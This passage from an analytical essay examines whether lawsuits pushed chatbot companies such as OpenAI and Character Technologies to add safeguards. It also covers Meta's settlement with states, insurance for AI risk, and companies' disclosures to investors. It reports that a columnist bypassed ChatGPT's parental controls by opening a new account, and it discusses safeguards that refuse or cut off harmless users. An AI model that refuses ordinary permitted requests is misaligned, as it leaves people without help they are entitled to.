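Vaccines are the usual example of liability nearly destroying a useful product. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court recounted that makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine faced nine suits between 1978 and 1981 but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

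Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Injured people claim from a fund financed by a tax on each dose, without having to prove fault. They can reject the award and sue, but *Bruesewitz* held that they can't sue over a vaccine's design. The economist Amy Finkelstein (2004) found that this law and two policies that increased demand for vaccines were associated with a 2.5-fold rise in new clinical trials for the diseases affected. Her study can't isolate the effect of the liability limit, and it measured trials, not safety. A whooping cough vaccine with milder side effects reached American children in the 1990s, after the limit took effect, but Japan had used one since 1981.

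The vaccine fund would be hard to copy for chatbots. It works partly because the law presumes that a vaccine caused any injury listed in a table if the injury appears within a set time after a dose. A similar rule for suicides within a month of using ChatGPT would cover many people whose deaths had nothing to do with it. Regulators must also approve a vaccine before anyone receives it, which limited the loss of protection when design suits ended, but no American regulator approves chatbots.

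The broadest study is by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore (1993). They compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using insurance data to estimate each company's expected liability costs. Spending on product research rose with these costs when they were low or moderate, and fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research spending by about 15 per cent. None of the manufacturers resembled a chatbot company, and because the study compared companies within one period, those with risky products may simply have needed more research.

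Still, that pattern suggests that one rule could have opposite effects on different AI companies. A few awards the size of the one in *K.G.M.* would be a moderate cost for Google but would ruin a startup with a single companion app.

### Suits and safeguards at AI companies

The chatbot companies have changed their products repeatedly since the first suits. The dates come from court filings and from the companies' own announcements.

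| Suit | Safeguard | Other pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, October 22, 2024 | Same day: crisis-line pop-up, a reminder after an hour's use, stricter settings for minors | National press coverage within a day |
| Two Texas families v. Character Technologies, December 9, 2024 | December 12: separate model for under-18s. March 2025: activity reports for parents | Texas attorney general opened an investigation on December 12 |
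| *Raine v. OpenAI*, August 26, 2025 | September 29: parental controls. October: model retrained to respond better to users in crisis | Federal Trade Commission inquiry, September 11. Senate hearing, September 16 |
| Three more families v. Character Technologies, September 2025 | Announced October 29: no open-ended chat for under-18s from November 25 | California enacted SB 243 on October 13. Senators introduced the GUARD Act on October 28 |
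| Seven suits v. OpenAI, November 6, 2025 | January 2026: software that estimates users' ages. February: GPT-4o withdrawn from ChatGPT | SB 243 took effect on January 1 |
| Seven Tumbler Ridge suits, April 2026 | February 26, before the suits: wider criteria for telling the police, direct contact with Canadian police | Canadian ministers threatened legislation |
| Thirty more Tumbler Ridge suits, then British Columbia's, September 2026 | Announced October 30: limits on weapons information for teenagers, automatic end to some chats, safety reports every six months | British Columbia sought a change to the Criminal Code. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 |

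The last column shows that in nearly every row a regulator, a legislature or the press was also pressuring the company in the same weeks, which makes the pattern less persuasive.

Some of the safeguards also began before the lawsuits that seem to have prompted them. On August 4, 2025, three weeks before the Raine family sued, OpenAI wrote that it was adding break reminders and working on recognising distress. It announced its age-estimation software in September 2025, two months before the seven November suits.

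Sixteen days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had, with expert help, loosened its criteria for contacting the police "several months ago". A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. She wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would have reported the account it banned in June 2025. If her dates are right, the change came before the shooting, so no suit over the shooting can have caused it. OpenAI did not answer when Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect.

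The letter's other promises, including better detection of banned users who return, came two days after a meeting with ministers. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that ministers left that meeting disappointed and that the justice minister threatened legislation. In September, days after British Columbia sued OpenAI, the province's attorney general asked Ottawa for a law that would hold AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

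Meta offers a rough comparison, since it apparently acted in response to a news story and a senator's anger, without a bereaved family suing over its chatbots. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta guidelines that had allowed the chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Within about two weeks, Meta said it was training them not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

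Liability may have mattered more at Character Technologies. Ending open-ended chat for minors went well beyond what SB 243 requires, and the company lost users as a result. The GUARD Act would have required something similar, but it had been introduced only a day earlier and is still not law. The company had an obvious reason not to wait, since it faced several suits over dead or injured children. Even here, we can't tell from the dates whether it acted out of fear of damages, legislation or bad publicity.

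Helland and Tabarrok could isolate the effect of liability because the law changed for some planes but not others. Chatbot companies usually change a product for everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. Better evidence may come from lawsuits against them, if discovery turns up messages in which managers weighed a safeguard against the company's legal exposure.

### Have the safeguards worked?

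The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations. The retrained model behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that unwanted replies in real conversations on these subjects had fallen by about 65 per cent.

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test cases and marked the results. The figures describe the model's replies, not what happened to the people who read them. Because the company picked test conversations that models tend to get wrong, the 9 per cent figure cannot be generalised to ordinary users.

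Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at the *Washington Post*, reported in October 2025 that he had bypassed the parental controls within minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Character Technologies has not shown where its teenage users went after it closed open-ended chat to them, and some may have moved to apps with fewer safeguards.

The only figure for police referrals is OpenAI's count of just over 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals concerned threats to particular people or led to charges. With 900 million weekly users, 200 referrals is about one for every 4.5 million users. That rate could mean that reviewers are careful or that OpenAI misses most of the danger.

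OpenAI linked to two news reports to support its claim that the referrals disrupt violent plans. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing a plan to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody before a court released him with an electronic tag. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators can't tell whether he was planning, writing fiction or responding to the chatbot's suggestions.

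Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often the new safeguards refuse or interrupt people who meant no harm. Some of the October 2026 measures will do so by design. OpenAI will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even when nothing suggests violent intent, which will affect young hunters as well as the few teenagers who plan an attack. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user of any age seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way. Harmless users such as crime novelists could easily seem fixated on violence.

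OpenAI has promised a first safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. As Rijo notes, the company has not committed to publishing the number of chats it ends automatically or the error rate of its age estimates. Without those figures, readers could see the benefits OpenAI chooses to report but not the drawbacks.

### What the Meta settlement requires

A settlement with a government can require a company to change its product, which a damages award for past harm does not do. The clearest recent example is Meta's agreement with state attorneys general over Instagram and Facebook, reached on August 26, 2026, eight days into a federal trial in Oakland and five months after the *K.G.M.* verdict. Judge Gonzalez Rogers approved it the same day, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

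The terms appear in California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). For users under eighteen, Meta must by default:

- limit use to two hours a day and block it between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction
- silence notifications at night and during school hours

It must also stop showing teenagers how many likes a post has, answer 90 per cent of their reports of harmful content within six hours, and offer them a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An independent auditor will have wide access to the company and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. A court order forbids misleading statements about safety features.

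Meta owes $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if other platforms accept similar terms and payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026). The daily limit would then drop to one hour and the night block would lengthen. Paying more makes commercial sense for Meta if its rivals have to follow the same rules. In *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), Meta complains that teenagers whom one app restricts simply move to another, and calls on TikTok and YouTube to join. The extra money also gives the states a reason to pursue those two platforms.

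Critics doubt that Meta's settlement with the states is enough. Florida and New Mexico did not join, and Florida's attorney general called the money "peanuts", according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. The guaranteed sum is about $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, and it wants action on the data practices behind the harm.

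Supporters credit the trial for Meta's settlement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, as saying the deal proves "the prospect of paying real money works". But he also credited a bill pending in California, so the lawsuit was not the only pressure on Meta.

Most of these terms would also suit an agreement between OpenAI and the states now suing it, because they would not change the chatbot's replies. If a company accepts a time limit in a settlement, the state also avoids a dispute over whether a law imposing one would violate the First Amendment. Limits on how affectionate or agreeable a chatbot may be would be harder to write, and an auditor would need a way to measure those traits.

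### What insurers will cover

Most American businesses carry general liability insurance, which covers bodily injury, property damage and a category called personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available in January 2026. One removes all three kinds of cover for harm arising from generative AI. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, which would leave a company uninsured against defamation suits like Robby Starbuck's.

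Other insurers wanted to go further. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Insurers worry most about correlated losses. A car crash involves one or two policyholders, but a fault in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

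Older policies may not help either, because general liability insurance covers accidents. A Delaware court has held that Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against the social media addiction suits, because the plaintiffs alleged deliberate design choices. Plaintiffs who allege that a company deliberately made its chatbot addictive strengthen their case for punitive damages, but they could leave a small company with no insurer to pay the award.

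Little of the specialist insurance for AI suits the injuries in these cases. Armilla, a startup working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling a policy in 2025 that pays when an AI system performs worse than it did at the start. The policy might never pay out for a chatbot whose safeguards had always failed in long conversations. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them. That comes closest to insurance that rewards care, but the company mainly serves businesses that deploy agents for commercial tasks.

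The large developers may have less insurance than they need. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, a figure one of its sources disputed. It also reported that the company had considered setting aside investors' money for claims. Fifty awards the size of the one in *K.G.M.* would use up $300 million. A shortfall matters more at a small deployer, which may have no other money to compensate victims.

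### What companies tell investors

Public companies in the United States must tell investors about their main risks, and must disclose a possible loss from litigation once the chance of it is more than remote. Meta has warned in its annual reports that generative AI exposes it to claims over harmful content, inaccuracy and defamation. Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, have also warned that flaws in their AI could lead to legal liability. These warnings include no dollar estimates, and lawyers write them partly to protect the companies from shareholder suits, so they are weak evidence that managers changed anything.

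A specific warning is more informative. In October 2025, Meta told investors that trials over young users were due in 2026 and might cause a material loss. Ten months later, it agreed to pay at least $12.19 billion. Character Technologies, which has restricted its product more than any other company in the table, is private and doesn't have to tell the public what it expects its lawsuits to cost.
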